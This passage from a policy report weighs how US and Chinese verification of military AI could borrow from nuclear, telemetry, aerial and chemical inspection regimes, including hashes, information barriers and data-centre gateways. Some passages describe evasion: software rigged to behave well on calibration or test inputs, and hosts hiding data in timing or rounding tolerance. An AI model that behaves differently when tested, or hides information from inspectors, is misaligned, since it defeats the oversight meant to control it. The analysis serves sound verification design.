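Van der Vink and Paine blame the long delay on officials who opposed a complete test ban and used the uncertainty as an argument. Both were close to the dispute. Van der Vink worked for a consortium of seismologists, and Paine for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American campaign group that had put three seismic stations around the Soviet site in 1986 under a private agreement. But Congress's Office of Technology Assessment independently supported their technical claim, finding in 1988 that CORRTEX would not be significantly more accurate than well-calibrated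 seismology.

Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet delegation in Nevada, thought the experiment's main result was personal contact between the two countries' weapons scientists, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Lab-to-Lab*.

For AI, the counterpart of a test site is a particular combination of chip, software and number format. Suppose an inspector with an H200 scores a host's output by how much it differs from the inspector's own. Honest output from another H200 averages 0.005, while honest output from an Ascend chip averages 0.020 (both numbers are invented). An inspector who knows only the first figure would accuse every honest Ascend user. Collecting more output would reduce the random error but not the bias, so the false accusation would look more certain.

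The parties could get the figure for Ascend by running a public model on both countries' chips, and observers from both sides should be present. Each new chip or major software version would need its own calibration. The American experience also suggests that the parties should correct for the chip with their best estimate, and then decide separately how large a remaining difference justifies a complaint. The 1977 panel instead built caution into the correction, which made lawful tests look illegal.

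Calibration is less useful for AI because the host can more easily manipulate what is being measured. The rock under Kazakhstan stayed the same after the experiment, and a seismic wave does not depend on the host's software. A country can muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity, but digging one takes a lot of work. A host can change its AI software in minutes, or include a hidden rule that makes the system behave well on the calibration inputs. The exercise would establish how much machines differ when none are rigged, but the inspector would still need other evidence that the battery's machine was not rigged.

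### Handing over the format with the data

During a flight test, a missile radios measurements of its performance, called telemetry, to the tester's engineers on the ground. The other side can also use telemetry to learn how much weight the missile lifts and how many warheads it releases. START, the 1991 treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, limited both. Encryption would have hidden this evidence, and even unencrypted telemetry would have been only a string of ones and zeros to a listener who did not know the format.

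With few exceptions, START required the tester to broadcast its telemetry unencrypted and hand over recordings within 50 days. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on Telemetric Information*, a country could encrypt data from retired types of missile, and from up to two tests a year of one existing type it had named in advance. Even then, it could encrypt only data about the front section, which carries the warheads, and only after that section had separated. It could never encrypt data about how the rocket stages worked.

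The tester also had to supply "interpretive data" explaining how to read the recording. Suppose one eight-bit entry is 01100100, which is binary for 100. If the conversion factor is 0.1 g per unit, where g is the acceleration due to gravity, the missile was accelerating at 10 g. Without the conversion factor and the name of the measurement, the entry could be a temperature.

The table lists the main items that START required, with a possible counterpart for the missile battery's log of recommendations and approvals.

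| START required | What the reader could do with it | Counterpart in the battery's log |
|---|---|---|
| Bits per word, words per frame, frames per second, and the pattern that marks a new frame | Cut the stream into separate entries | Length and order of the fields in each record |
| A label and a location for every entry | Follow one measurement through the whole flight | A label for every field, even those whose meaning stays secret |
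| All methods of encoding, including compression and error correction | Recover the original numbers | Compression method, character set and treatment of missing values |
| Names and conversion factors for selected measurements | Calculate acceleration, and the times of stage separation and warhead release | Meaning of "recommended", "approved" and "launched", and the clock's time zone and precision |
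| An explanation of gaps and poor recordings | Tell a fault from an evasion | Periods when the recorder was off, with reasons |

The second and fourth rows describe a useful compromise. The tester had to label every entry, but had to explain what an entry measured and give conversion factors only for the measurements needed to work out acceleration, separations and releases. The receiving side could therefore separate all the entries in the stream while learning the meaning of only those relevant to the treaty. A military might accept the same terms for its battery's log, especially if they covered only staged exercises, just as START covered test flights.

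The two countries' recorders also differed. The original text required each side to demonstrate its tapes and playback equipment within 120 days of signing, and to let the other acquire the equipment. Later, under the US Department of State's *START Treaty Annex 1 to the Telemetry Protocol*, the United States and Russia gave each other playback machines, listed by make and model. *START Treaty Annex 4 to the Telemetry Protocol* adds training, maintenance and spare parts. Exchanging equipment is a simple way to deal with incompatible recorders, and two governments could do the same with log readers for military AI, provided neither connected the other's machine to a secret network.

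Under START, the country receiving a tape had 45 days to report that it was incomplete or unreadable, and the tester then had 30 days to explain the problem or send a new copy. A country that changed its recording format had to describe the new one 60 days before the test. The parties later extended the deadline for interpretive data from 50 days to 65. A military that updated its battery's software every month could not give 60 days' notice of every change, so it would have to keep the log format fixed while the rest of the software changed.

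The receiving side could check the tapes against the broadcast, which its own antennas could pick up. Hot charged gas around a warhead blocks radio signals for part of the descent, so the tester could record the measurements from that part on board and, if it recovered the recording, hand it over. Where possible, the tester also had to broadcast the measurements from before and after the gap, and to send some of the recorded ones once the signal returned. The receiving side could then check that the recording matched what it had received.

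An inspector checking a battery's log would have only the records that the host's equipment had made. Another country can compare a missile's acceleration data with the path its own radars observe, but it could compare the recorded time of an officer's approval only with the launch. The recorder that Gubrud and Altmann proposed putting on the launcher would supply some of the missing evidence, although the host would have custody of the recorder.

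START's successor, New START, required less telemetry sharing. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation reported during the negotiations that Russia argued it should no longer have to share telemetry, and that the dispute was delaying the treaty. New START required the parties to share only an agreed amount of recordings, and excluded data from the warheads' re-entry vehicles. After Russia suspended its participation in 2023, it refused to meet in the treaty's commission to agree the amount. The US State Department responded that the United States would not provide telemetry unilaterally, according to Inside Defense. A duty to share AI logs would last longer if the treaty itself set the number of records instead of requiring a new decision each year.

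Secrecy rules also prevented outside experts from helping. *START Treaty Annex 3 to the Telemetry Protocol* barred each country from publishing the other's recordings without agreement. A similar rule for AI logs would make militaries more willing to share them, but it would also prevent independent researchers from finding errors in either government's reading of the data.

### Limiting how much an inspector can see

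The Treaty on Open Skies, which came into force in 2002, let its members fly unarmed observation aircraft over one another's territory. The members' cameras differed in quality, so without a common limit, the richest states would have learned the most, and every host would have worried about what a better camera might reveal.

The Open Skies negotiators limited photographs to a ground resolution no finer than 30 centimetres. The treaty text, which the Government of Canada publishes, defines ground resolution as the smallest distance between two objects that an observer can still tell apart. *Treaty on Open Skies*, a reference article, states that 30 centimetres is fine enough to tell a tank from a truck and that every sensor had to be commercially available to all members.

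A camera captures finer detail from lower down, so a limit on detail sets a minimum height for each camera. Under a 30-centimetre limit, a camera that resolves 30 centimetres from 2,000 metres may not be used below that height, because it would resolve about 15 centimetres from 1,000 metres. Experts from the member states established each sensor's minimum height by photographing test targets on the ground. This joint certification also confirmed that the aircraft carried only permitted sensors, as GKToday's *Treaty on Open Skies* describes. The host could inspect the aircraft again before a flight or insist on supplying its own.

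The observing state and the host both received copies of the images, and other members could buy them. The host therefore knew exactly what its rival had seen. If the two states disagreed about what was on an airfield, they could at least start from the same photograph.

New technology strained the arrangement. In 2016 Russia asked to replace film with digital sensors. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Open Skies Treaty* (2017) records that some critics feared this would give Russia more precise intelligence. Others replied that digital cameras were inevitable and that every member could buy the pictures. The United States let the aircraft with the new sensors fly. The treaty's larger problems were political. Washington accused Russia of restricting flights over some areas and left in 2020, and Russia left a year later.

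Negotiators could agree on a similar limit for a shared check on AI. They might let the inspector show the battery's software 500 staged radar pictures on each visit and see which target it recommended, but not the scores behind the recommendation. Engineers from both countries would examine the test equipment beforehand to confirm that it could record only the pictures and recommendations, and each government would keep a copy of both. Designers of warhead inspections have gone further and limited the result to pass or fail.

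Limiting the resolution of photographs is easier than limiting an inspector's test questions, though. Flying at 2,000 metres restricts every photograph in the same way, but what an inspector learns from testing software on 500 radar pictures depends on which pictures are used. A well-chosen set could reveal how to hide a vehicle from the software, while a random set ten times as large might not. A limit on the number of pictures would therefore work only if the inspector drew them at random from an agreed pool and the host could not train its software on that pool.

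### Running trials before there was a treaty

A ban on all nuclear tests was harder to check than a limit of 150 kilotons, because inspectors would have to find small explosions among thousands of earthquakes. In 1958 a conference of experts in Geneva discussed a network of 160 to 170 monitoring posts, which nobody built. The Americans estimated that 100 events a year would still need an inspection, while the Soviets estimated 20. This disagreement was an early form of the 1963 dispute over the number of inspections.

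Experts continued to meet occasionally until 1973. According to *The GSE Story* (Console, 2025), two Swedish researchers, Ola Dahlman and Hans Israelsson, then concluded that such meetings would achieve nothing without a permanent group. In July 1976 the disarmament negotiators in Geneva set up the Group of Scientific Experts to design an international seismic network. American scientists attended its first session that August, and Soviet scientists had joined by August 1977. A Chinese expert was attending by 1986, so China has taken part in a long technical collaboration of this kind.

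The group began with what its members' equipment could already do. Each station would telex a few numbers for every signal, such as its arrival time and wave size, in a standard format. It would send the full recording only when another country asked. This saved capacity on slow lines and let countries with old instruments take part.

The group's second global test, in the spring of 1991, produced the result most relevant to AI. For 42 days, 34 countries sent data from 60 stations to four experimental centres, in Canberra, Moscow, Stockholm and Washington. Each centre analysed the signals and listed the events it found, and the four reconciled their lists daily. The report to the Conference on Disarmament (1991) found format errors in less than 2% of 36,000 messages. But only about 40% of the events in the final lists had been reported by all four centres, and 60% by at least three.

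A common format had therefore not been enough to produce a common answer. Some of the disagreement probably arose because about a fifth of the reported signals arrived late. Analysts also had to decide which signals belonged to the same event, and they left more than half unmatched to any event. Similarly, two governments reading the same log from a missile battery might agree on every time and field but disagree about whether a command sent after a lost connection counted as a new decision.

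For its third test, which began full operation in 1995, the group used one centre instead of four, with an international staff in Arlington, Virginia. By August 1996 the test involved 60 countries. Ringdal, the group's scientific secretary, reports in *Monitoring a CTBT* (1996) that different types of instrument and communication link worked well together as long as they met minimum standards for function, format and calibration. Ringdal also found it valuable to have the system evaluated by experts who knew it well but did not run it. Recruiting countries took much longer than expected, and data security still needed work.

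The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which opened for signature in September 1996, adopted the group's design. Its data centre in Vienna took over the Arlington software in stages, finishing in 2002. Stations send digitally signed data in common formats. The centre distributes the data and its list of events, and gives national centres free software to do their own analysis. The treaty leaves it to the member states, not the centre, to decide whether an event was a nuclear test. The seismic stations also needed years of further calibration, for which specialists from about twenty countries met annually.

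The network, which will have 337 facilities when complete, detected all six of North Korea's declared nuclear tests. It operates provisionally because the treaty has never come into force. China and the United States both take part, although they have signed but not ratified the treaty and it does not yet fully bind them. This precedent suggests that countries could share technical work on AI before a treaty is in force, but that the work may not lead to one.

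The group's history also does not show that the technical work needs two decades. In the Conference on Disarmament's *Final Record of the Seven Hundred and Forty-Eighth Plenary Meeting* (1996), Dahlman, by then the group's chairman, said that progress had been slow for a long time because a test ban was not a realistic prospect. He thought real progress required political will, and that clearer instructions from the diplomats would have helped greatly. He also said the group had learned that "paper work is not enough", since its experiments had produced results it could not have obtained otherwise.

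A long trial could be useful even though AI hardware changes much faster than seismometers do. The seismologists kept their basic design while replacing nearly all the equipment. They started with telex lines that carried 80 bits a second, and the Vienna centre now handles 36 gigabytes a day. Rules about what a record must contain and who analyses it could similarly outlast several generations of chips.

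A first trial for AI could be small and use no secrets. American and Chinese laboratories would exchange 1,000 invented battery logs, some with planted faults such as an approval after the launch or a slow clock. Each laboratory would report which logs broke the rule, and a third group would compare the reports. If the laboratories agreed on 99% of the formats but only 40% of the verdicts, the negotiators would know they had to work on the definitions. The two governments could run the trial under the AI dialogue they have already agreed to hold.

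Earthquakes gave the seismologists a constant stream of real signals that every country could record and none needed to hide, but the trial could not supply an equivalent. A station in Norway can record an explosion in Kazakhstan without permission from anyone there, whereas a government would get the real log of a launch by another country's battery only if that country handed it over.

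## Checking without exposing secrets, using equipment from both sides

Any machine that reads a missile battery's logs or re-runs its model will handle military secrets. The host may fear that a machine built by the inspector copies what it reads, while the inspector may fear that one built by the host reports a pass whatever it finds. Specialists in nuclear inspection use "certification" for the host's task of making sure the equipment leaks nothing, and "authentication" for the inspector's task of making sure the result comes from a genuine measurement. The two tasks conflict because the host wants to seal the machine and the inspector wants to take it apart.

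Scientists have worked on this problem for nuclear warheads since the late 1980s. Radiation from a warhead can confirm that it is genuine, but a full measurement would also reveal the design. *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances* gives this as one reason American and Russian treaties limited missiles and bombers instead of warheads. Researchers have built many prototypes, but no treaty has relied on one.

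### Boxes that answer yes or no

An information barrier is equipment or a procedure that measures something secret and releases only an agreed answer, such as pass or fail. One early design came from the Trilateral Initiative, in which the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) worked from 1996 to 2002 on inspecting plutonium from nuclear weapons. *Attribute Verification Systems with Information Barriers for Classified Forms of Plutonium* (Langner, Hsue and colleagues, 2001) describes a detector that would check whether an object contains plutonium, whether the ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 is below 0.1, and whether there is more plutonium than an agreed minimum. The inspector would see only yes-or-no answers.

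To protect the host, the design called for shielding against stray signals, program memory that nobody could rewrite, and no hard drives. If anyone opened the cabinet during a secret measurement, a "security watchdog" would cut the power, erasing the data. To help the inspector, the machine also had an open mode that displayed all its data while measuring samples that were not secret. The measuring electronics received no signal showing which mode was on, so the host could not easily rig them to behave differently with secret objects.

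A box for testing AI could also have an open mode, with a public model in place of the secret one. But it would be harder to prevent the box from detecting which mode it is in, because a computer has to read a model to run it, so its software could tell one model from another.

American laboratories built two prototypes, in 1999 and 2000. Intermittent faults appeared in secure mode but not in open mode, and the engineers spent a long time looking for causes without any diagnostic information. Langner and colleagues suggested displaying error codes that only the host could see. That would help with repairs, but the inspector would have to accept the host's explanation of why a test had failed.

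By 2002, new administrations in Washington and Moscow had declared the initiative a success and decided to end it. They left individual states to negotiate inspections with the IAEA, but none did. *Results and Lessons from the Trilateral Initiative* (VCDNP, 2014) reports that Thomas Shea, who had headed the IAEA's office for the initiative, named authentication of the instruments as an unresolved problem. Scientists continued the technical work and demonstrated a prototype in 2009.

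### Building together and choosing at random

From 2007, Britain and Norway instead designed the equipment jointly from the start. In June 2009 they field-tested two prototypes at a mock dismantlement site, using harmless substitutes for plutonium (UK-Norway Initiative, 2010). A later version checked whether the ratio of plutonium-239 to plutonium-240 was above a threshold. Norway and the United Kingdom's *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015) describes tests of this version on plutonium samples of several hundred grams at Dounreay in Scotland in 2012, and another test in 2014 after improvements to the analysis.

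The team wrote two versions of the software that did the same calculation, to learn which one a suspicious partner could check more easily. One was in Ada, a programming language that a program called a compiler translates into the binary code the processor runs. The other was in assembly language, which is much closer to that binary code. In 2015 the two governments still called the device a research tool and said several factors would make it challenging to use in a real inspection.

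In a December 2010 exercise, Norwegians played the inspectors at a British nuclear weapons establishment. Their hosts would not give them plans of the building or describe how the warhead container was made, so the inspectors could not judge whether someone could fool the detector from outside. They left without a suitable inspection plan. An inspector of military AI would have the same difficulty, even with a fully trustworthy test box, if the host refused to explain what was plugged into it.

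In the same exercise, the host insisted on supplying and operating the equipment. In return it accepted random selection and confirmatory inspection, according to slides from the UK government (2012). Random selection is an easy way to make tampering risky. Suppose the host supplies ten identical devices and has tampered with three. The inspector picks five at random to take home and dismantle, and the host uses one of the other five for the measurement. The inspector has only a 1 in 12 chance of picking none of the three tampered devices. The host can let the inspector take the five because they have never been used near anything secret.

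*A physical unclonable neutron sensor for nuclear arms control inspections* describes the reverse arrangement, in which the inspector makes the detectors and the host may choose a few at random and destroy them in testing. Either way, the party that takes the equipment apart must be able to recognise tampering, which is much easier with a simple neutron detector than with a chip containing billions of transistors.

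### Trusting a processor from the 1970s

*Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* (Kütt and Glaser, 2019) reports that thirty years of research had not produced an information barrier that a host would allow near a real warhead and an inspector would trust. It attributes this failure to mistrust of the electronics. Most earlier prototypes used fairly complex processors, commercial operating systems or proprietary parts. Kütt and Glaser wanted electronics simple enough for both sides to understand completely.

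Kütt and Glaser's device runs on an Apple IIe, a home computer from the early 1980s. Its 6502 processor dates from the 1970s and has 4,237 transistors. Enthusiasts have photographed the chip, worked out its whole circuit and rebuilt it transistor by transistor. Kütt and Glaser also argue that nobody making the chip forty years ago would have planted a flaw to defeat a warhead inspection that did not yet exist. Such a weak processor leaves little room for hidden functions, and the device's entire program takes up about 4,000 bytes.

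The device counts gamma rays from an object, sorts them into twelve energy bands and compares the counts with those from a reference object:

χ² = Σ (M − T)² / T

Here M is the count measured in a band, T is the count for the reference, and Σ adds the results for all twelve bands. If a band should hold 10,000 counts and holds 10,300, it adds 9 to the total. At 11,000 counts it would add 100, which was the provisional limit for the whole object. The device clearly distinguished a cobalt source from the same source with a little caesium nearby, in 150 measurements of each that took two to three minutes apiece. However, the sources were weak laboratory samples, and the add-on boards that connect the detector contain more modern parts, including a bought-in power supply.

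*Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (2026) reports the first complete measuring chain with no digital logic, firmware or programmable component in the signal path, so there is no software to authenticate.

Inspectors of military AI can use only part of this approach. A 1 MHz processor could not run any model worth inspecting, but it could probably hash a short launch record in a few seconds. Simple electronics would therefore suit the recorder that Gubrud and Altmann proposed for each weapon much better than a machine that repeats the targeting model's calculations.

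### Attributes and templates

The plutonium detectors of the Trilateral Initiative and the UK-Norway project measure attributes, which are properties that the parties agree a genuine object should have. Kütt and Glaser's device uses a template, a set of measurements from an object that the inspector already accepts as genuine.

Attribute checks are easier for a host to accept because nobody has to keep a secret reference. But once the parties agree on thresholds, the host knows exactly what will pass, as Glaser, Barak and Goldston point out in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*. Any lump of plutonium with the right composition and mass would pass. A template can distinguish one type of warhead from another and reveal missing material. However, the template is itself secret, so somebody has to guard it, and the inspector needs a reason to believe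 that the object used to make it was genuine.

Comparing hashes is a template method, and in one respect such methods are easier to use on AI than on warheads, because the hash of a secret model does not have to be kept secret. Inspectors still have to test the registered model itself. If they do not, and a thousand launchers match the registered hash, they know only that the launchers all have the same model.

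An agreed limit on what the software may do would be an attribute. Checking that limit means running the secret model, so the check needs some kind of information barrier.

### Measuring without recording the secret

Glaser, Barak and Goldston looked for a way to compare two warheads without ever recording secret data. They borrowed the zero-knowledge proof from cryptography and illustrated it with marbles. Alice has two bags and wants to show Bob that they hold the same number of marbles without telling him the number. She prepares ten pairs of buckets and puts an equal, randomly chosen number of marbles in the two buckets of each pair. Bob counts the marbles in nine of the pairs and finds that they match, so he has good reason to trust the tenth. Alice then empties one bag into each bucket of that last pair. If each bag held 40 marbles and each bucket already held 613, Bob counts 653 in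 both, which shows him that the bags were equal without revealing that they held 40.

*A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014) replaces the marbles with neutrons. A beam passes through the warhead to a row of detectors, and each neutron a detector registers leaves a tiny bubble in a gel. Dense parts of the warhead block more neutrons, so the pattern of bubbles would normally reveal its interior. To prevent this, the host secretly loads each detector with bubbles beforehand. Suppose the agreed total is 1,200 and a genuine warhead adds 700 bubbles at one position and 450 at another. The host preloads 500 at the first and 750 at the second. After the measurement, both detectors hold about 1,200 bubbles, the same count an unloaded detector would show with nothing in the beam.

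A host with a fake warhead could preload the detectors with a pattern that suits the fake. To guard against this, the protocol lets the inspector choose at the last moment which set of preloaded detectors to use on the reference warhead and which on the object under test. If the two objects differ, the host can only guess which set will be used on which. Slides by Glaser (2015) put the inspector's confidence at 50% after one round and 95% after five.

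Philippe, Goldston and colleagues tested the method on blocks of steel and aluminium under a cover (*A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, 2016). When the test object matched the reference, the seven detectors showed a flat pattern with only random variation. The team then tried four altered arrangements, and three stood out clearly. The fourth, in which one aluminium cube replaced a steel one, gave a result that a matching object would produce about once in 77 tries, so a real inspection would have needed more measurements or a stricter limit.

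Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories, an American weapons laboratory, reviewed the protocol in *Zero Knowledge Protocol* and found that every inspection requires a reference warhead that the inspector trusts. Without one, all the objects could be identical and still be no different from an empty container. They also found that the protocol protects secrets only when the objects match. A wrong neutron dose or a slight misalignment lets part of the preloaded pattern show through, and small errors could add up over many inspections. An inspector would want to see the equipment reject a fake, but that test can leak secrets.

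The Sandia group thought more highly of the inspector's late choice, which can be useful with any kind of detector and makes authenticating each piece of equipment less important. This method would also work well for AI. The host could seal several test machines and several sets of staged radar pictures, and the inspector would decide on the day which machine ran which set.

### A restricted answer in routine use

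Chemical inspectors already use an instrument whose output can be restricted. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) can send inspectors to a factory with a device that separates a sample into its component chemicals and breaks each one into fragments. The weights of the fragments form a pattern that identifies the chemical. The full results could reveal a company's manufacturing process, so the software can run in a "blinded" mode that compares each pattern with an agreed library and reports only matches with chemicals relevant to the treaty.

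The host has the right to examine the equipment on arrival, watch the analysis and keep part of each sample. These rights protect it against a false accusation, since it can have its own portion analysed. But if the host disputes a match reported by the software, settling the dispute may require looking at some of the data that the blinded mode hid.

This works partly because the question is so specific. A nerve agent has the same pattern in every country, and the treaty's members have approved the library. It also helps that the secrets involved are less sensitive than those of a warhead or a targeting system, and that the instruments belong to an international body instead of a rival. No comparable library exists for forbidden behaviour in software, so the OPCW's arrangement would better suit narrower facts about an AI system, such as whether any program on a machine is missing from the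 agreed list.

### Watching the cables of a data centre

Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, argued that secure, privacy-preserving ways to inspect AI chips, if developed, could reduce secrecy concerns to a level that states accepted in nuclear arms control. The warhead research suggests that such methods would be hard to develop. In the inspections that states accepted, inspectors mostly counted missiles or measured civilian nuclear material, and did not have to look inside the most secret object, the warhead.

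*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a gateway on the cables that connect an AI data centre to the outside world. Without looking inside the chips, the gateway would give the inspector a hash of everything that enters or leaves, while the host kept the data.

Suppose an officer elsewhere sends a question to a model in the data centre. The request arrives encrypted, and the host's equipment decrypts it before it reaches the gateway. The gateway hashes the contents and passes them to the chips. The model's answer takes the same route in reverse. The hash goes to the inspector over a separate optical fibre, and both sides record the time.

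A component called a warden also rewrites technical details of the traffic that the sender could otherwise choose freely, and sends the packets out on a fixed schedule, so that the host can't hide information in those details or in the timing. Some of the replacement values have to be random, and neither side would trust the other to pick them. Each side's device therefore commits to a number, both devices then reveal their numbers, and the warden combines them into a value that is random if at least one of the numbers was.

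Perhaps months later, the inspector picks some hashes and challenges the host to account for them. The host takes the matching inputs and outputs to a secure facility, which repeats the computation and hashes the result. If the new hash matches the old one, the inspector knows that the data centre produced the output the host declared, but still has not read that output. The number of challenges does not need to grow with the traffic. If the host had misreported one record in 1,000, 3,200 random challenges would have a 96% chance of exposing at least one false record.

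Each side can watch what the other's processors do, so the design doesn't need a processor that both trust. It relies on passive optical splitters, which divide the light in a fibre so that a second party receives a copy. The splitters have no software and need no power.

| Part of the gateway | How one side checks the other |
|---|---|
| Random-number devices, one from each side | Each must commit to its number before seeing the other's |
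| Warden that rewrites the traffic details | Both sides know the agreed numbers and receive a copy of the warden's output |
| Inspector's hash processor | The host receives a copy of every hash and recomputes it from its own data |
| Host's timing device on the inspector's fibre | The inspector receives a copy of what comes out and compares it with what went in |

The third row matters most to the host. The inspector's processor sees the decrypted traffic and without safeguards could send out anything. But it can send data only through the fibre that the host is watching, and the host's timing device removes any message hidden in the spacing of the hashes. As with the bubble detectors, both sides trust simple physics instead of a complicated device.

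A hash can still reveal a very short message, because the inspector can hash every likely message and look for a match. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that one specialised chip could recover a meaningful sequence of fewer than seven tokens within a month. They recommend hashing longer stretches of traffic together. A military channel that carried only "approve" or "refuse" would need a secret random number added to each message.

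The storage is affordable. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that 100,000 chips working at full speed would produce 1,260 petabytes of output in a year. The hard drives to store it would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of such a data centre. They describe this as a pessimistic upper limit.

### What the gateway assumes

Nobody has built the gateway. Cankaya and colleagues expect a small demonstration to take a few engineers a few months, and similar parts already work in stock exchanges and military networks. Their design depends on several conditions that it does not ensure.

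The gateway must be the building's only outside connection. Somebody has to guard the site against others, including radio signals, but the host controls the site. The inspector therefore needs people or sensors there, which requires the kind of access that the British hosts were reluctant to give in 2010.

The secure facility must also be able to repeat the host's computation exactly. If the inspector has to tolerate small differences, the host could use them to hide information in what it sends. Under worst-case assumptions for 200,000 chips, Cankaya and colleagues estimate this leak at about 40 megabits a second, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in under three days. Exact replay would prevent most of the leak, but the host would have to disclose details such as software versions and batch sizes. Equipping the facility with the host's type of chip, behind a second gateway, would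 avoid the rounding differences between Nvidia and Huawei hardware.

Finally, the design is meant to stop results from leaving the data centre unrecorded, but it does not stop the host from running an undeclared program inside or limit hidden messages coming in. This compromise is reasonable for a commercial service, whose results are useless until they reach a customer, but weaker for a military data centre, where even a one-word answer could matter. The gateway also does not check whether a declared computation was allowed.

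### Chips that both blocs help to build

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) proposes placing a small security processor beside each AI chip, inside a tamper-proof enclosure, to check claims about what the chip has done. It discusses three ways rival countries could come to trust the processor.

The countries could examine an existing design, which is probably the fastest option. But commercial designers work to tight deadlines and plan for weaker attackers than a foreign intelligence service. Cryptographers have also speculated that the NSA deliberately weakened two American encryption standards, one of them from the 1970s.

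The countries could instead design a new processor together and justify every choice to each other, as Britain and Norway did on a smaller scale. Even if the design is honest, someone could alter the chips at the factory. Aarne and Petrie suggest having representatives of each bloc on site and sending finished chips at random to different testing centres. If inspectors examined one device in 1,000 in detail, they would have a 63% chance of examining at least one of 1,000 altered devices. Cankaya and colleagues are more doubtful about such checks. They cite a 2026 survey of ways to verify chip design and manufacture, which concluded that no single technique gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary.

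The third way is to pair components. Each bloc makes its own security processor to the same specification, every output passes through both, and the device locks if their results differ. Rounding differences between Nvidia and Huawei chips need not cause false alarms, because the paired processors would mainly do exact operations such as hashing and checking signatures. A country outside both blocs could trust the pair as long as it did not think the blocs were colluding. Aarne and Petrie expect the cost to be tolerable if, for example, security rose from 5% to 10% of the AI chip's price.

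Pairing still requires a shared component to compare the two outputs, and an enclosure that both blocs trust has to protect that component. Aarne and Petrie suggest nesting several enclosures, each made by a different bloc. They consider enclosures harder to verify than chip logic or software because physical security is a less established science.

### Which designs could reach a weapon

The table compares the main designs. The last two columns are a judgement based on how each one works.

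| Design | What both sides must still trust | Stage reached | In a data centre | In a fielded weapon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network gateway | The splitters and the guards around the site | Detailed design | Good fit, if exact replay works | Only the splitter and hashing, on a fixed cable |
| Jointly designed chip | The factory and the enclosure | Proposal, with some open-source parts available | Good fit for new equipment | Possible in new weapons, after many years |
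| Paired chips | The enclosure and the comparison inside it | Proposal | Good fit | In a recorder, but not in the firing circuit |
| Secure replay facility | Joint control of the building | Proposal | Good fit | Reaches only files and staged inputs taken from the weapon |
| Simple recorder with an old processor | A few well-understood parts | Similar devices tested with radiation sources | Too slow for the traffic | Good fit for launch records |

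Data centres have the advantage of staying in one place, with power, space and a limited number of cables. For existing data centres, Baker and colleagues favour devices outside the chips, because some kinds could be added to hardware that is not itself secure. Chips with built-in checks might reveal more about what a data centre was doing, but the owner might have to replace its existing chips.

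A weapon has to work under attack, often without any contact with a treaty organisation, so no military would accept a pair of chips that stopped a launcher whenever a rival's component failed. Militaries would object nearly as much to the warden in the gateway, because every message would pass through it and it could delay or block a command.

A passive splitter is easier to accept because it could copy the signal on the optical cable between the missile battery's console and its launcher, but could not send or delay commands. A recorder with one processor from each bloc would hash the copied signal. If the two processors disagreed, the recorder would store both results for the next inspection and the launcher would keep working. The recorder should keep its hashes on site until that inspection, because sending them immediately would reveal to the other side when the battery was active.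 The splitter would show which commands travelled through that cable, but not whether the launcher had another way to receive them.

Drones are harder to check because many receive commands by radio or act without commands. Inspectors could still take the model files from drones at a depot, run them in a secure facility, and compare the results with those of the registered version.

### Proving that the checking software is correct

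Any design the parties choose will include software, and each side will want to know that the software does only what the agreement says. Testing cannot fully establish this because nobody can try every input, but formal verification can cover every case within a stated limit. Engineers express a property mathematically, such as "this program never writes outside its own memory", and write a proof that the code has it. A small program called a proof checker then confirms each step of the proof.

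This suits countries that distrust each other, because neither has to trust whoever wrote the proof. An American team or an AI model could write it, and Chinese engineers could check it with their own proof checker on a Chinese computer.

Formal verification has been too expensive for most projects. Verifying seL4, a small operating-system core that Aarne and Petrie suggest as a possible building block, took about 20 person-years. The code in an information barrier or a launch recorder could be much shorter, as Kütt and Glaser's program is, and so take less work to verify. AI models that can write proofs should reduce the work further.

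A proof covers only the property it states. A program proven not to crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size could still print a secret on the screen. For the launch recorder, the two governments would have to agree on a stronger property, and negotiating it could take longer than proving it. They might require, for example, that nothing leaves the device except hashes and times, and that each hash depends only on the signal from the cable.

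The proof also has to cover the binary code in the device, because a faulty or compromised compiler could turn proven source code into a program that behaves differently. This kind of problem led Britain and Norway to try assembly language. Engineers can extend a proof to the binary code, and each country can then confirm that its copy is identical to the file the proof covers.

Even then, the proof assumes that the chip carries out its instructions correctly. Engineers can also prove things about a chip's design, but the factory might make something different, and an attestation signed by the suspect chip could not rule this out. Someone has to examine the chip itself. For the 6502, that means comparing 4,237 transistors with a published photograph. For a modern processor, the two sides would have to compare billions, and the inspection could destroy the chip they wanted to use.

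## Testing how a military AI system behaves

Hashes and recomputation can show which model a missile battery runs, but not what the model will recommend when an airliner with a broken transponder flies towards a naval base. To find out, inspectors have to give the software many such situations and score its answers. Suppose the United States and China test each other's batteries this way and both systems score 95%. The scores are comparable only if the two governments have agreed on every point in the table. The table's examples are invented.

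| What to agree on | How it can differ between the two countries | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Scenarios | One battery's test is set in a crowded strait, the other's in an empty desert | The desert system looks safer because it meets few hard cases |
| Scoring rule | One side counts "prepare to fire" as a recommendation to fire | The same answer passes in one country and fails in the other |
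| Language versions | A warning is blunt in Chinese and vague in English | A difference in wording looks like a difference between systems |
| Access to tools | Only one system can look up flight plans during the test | The other makes mistakes it would not make in service |
| Effort to draw out abilities | Engineers spend a month on instructions for one system and a day on the other | The second looks less capable than it is |
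| Hidden test items | One host has seen the items and trained its software on them | The score measures memory |

### Equal effort and hidden questions

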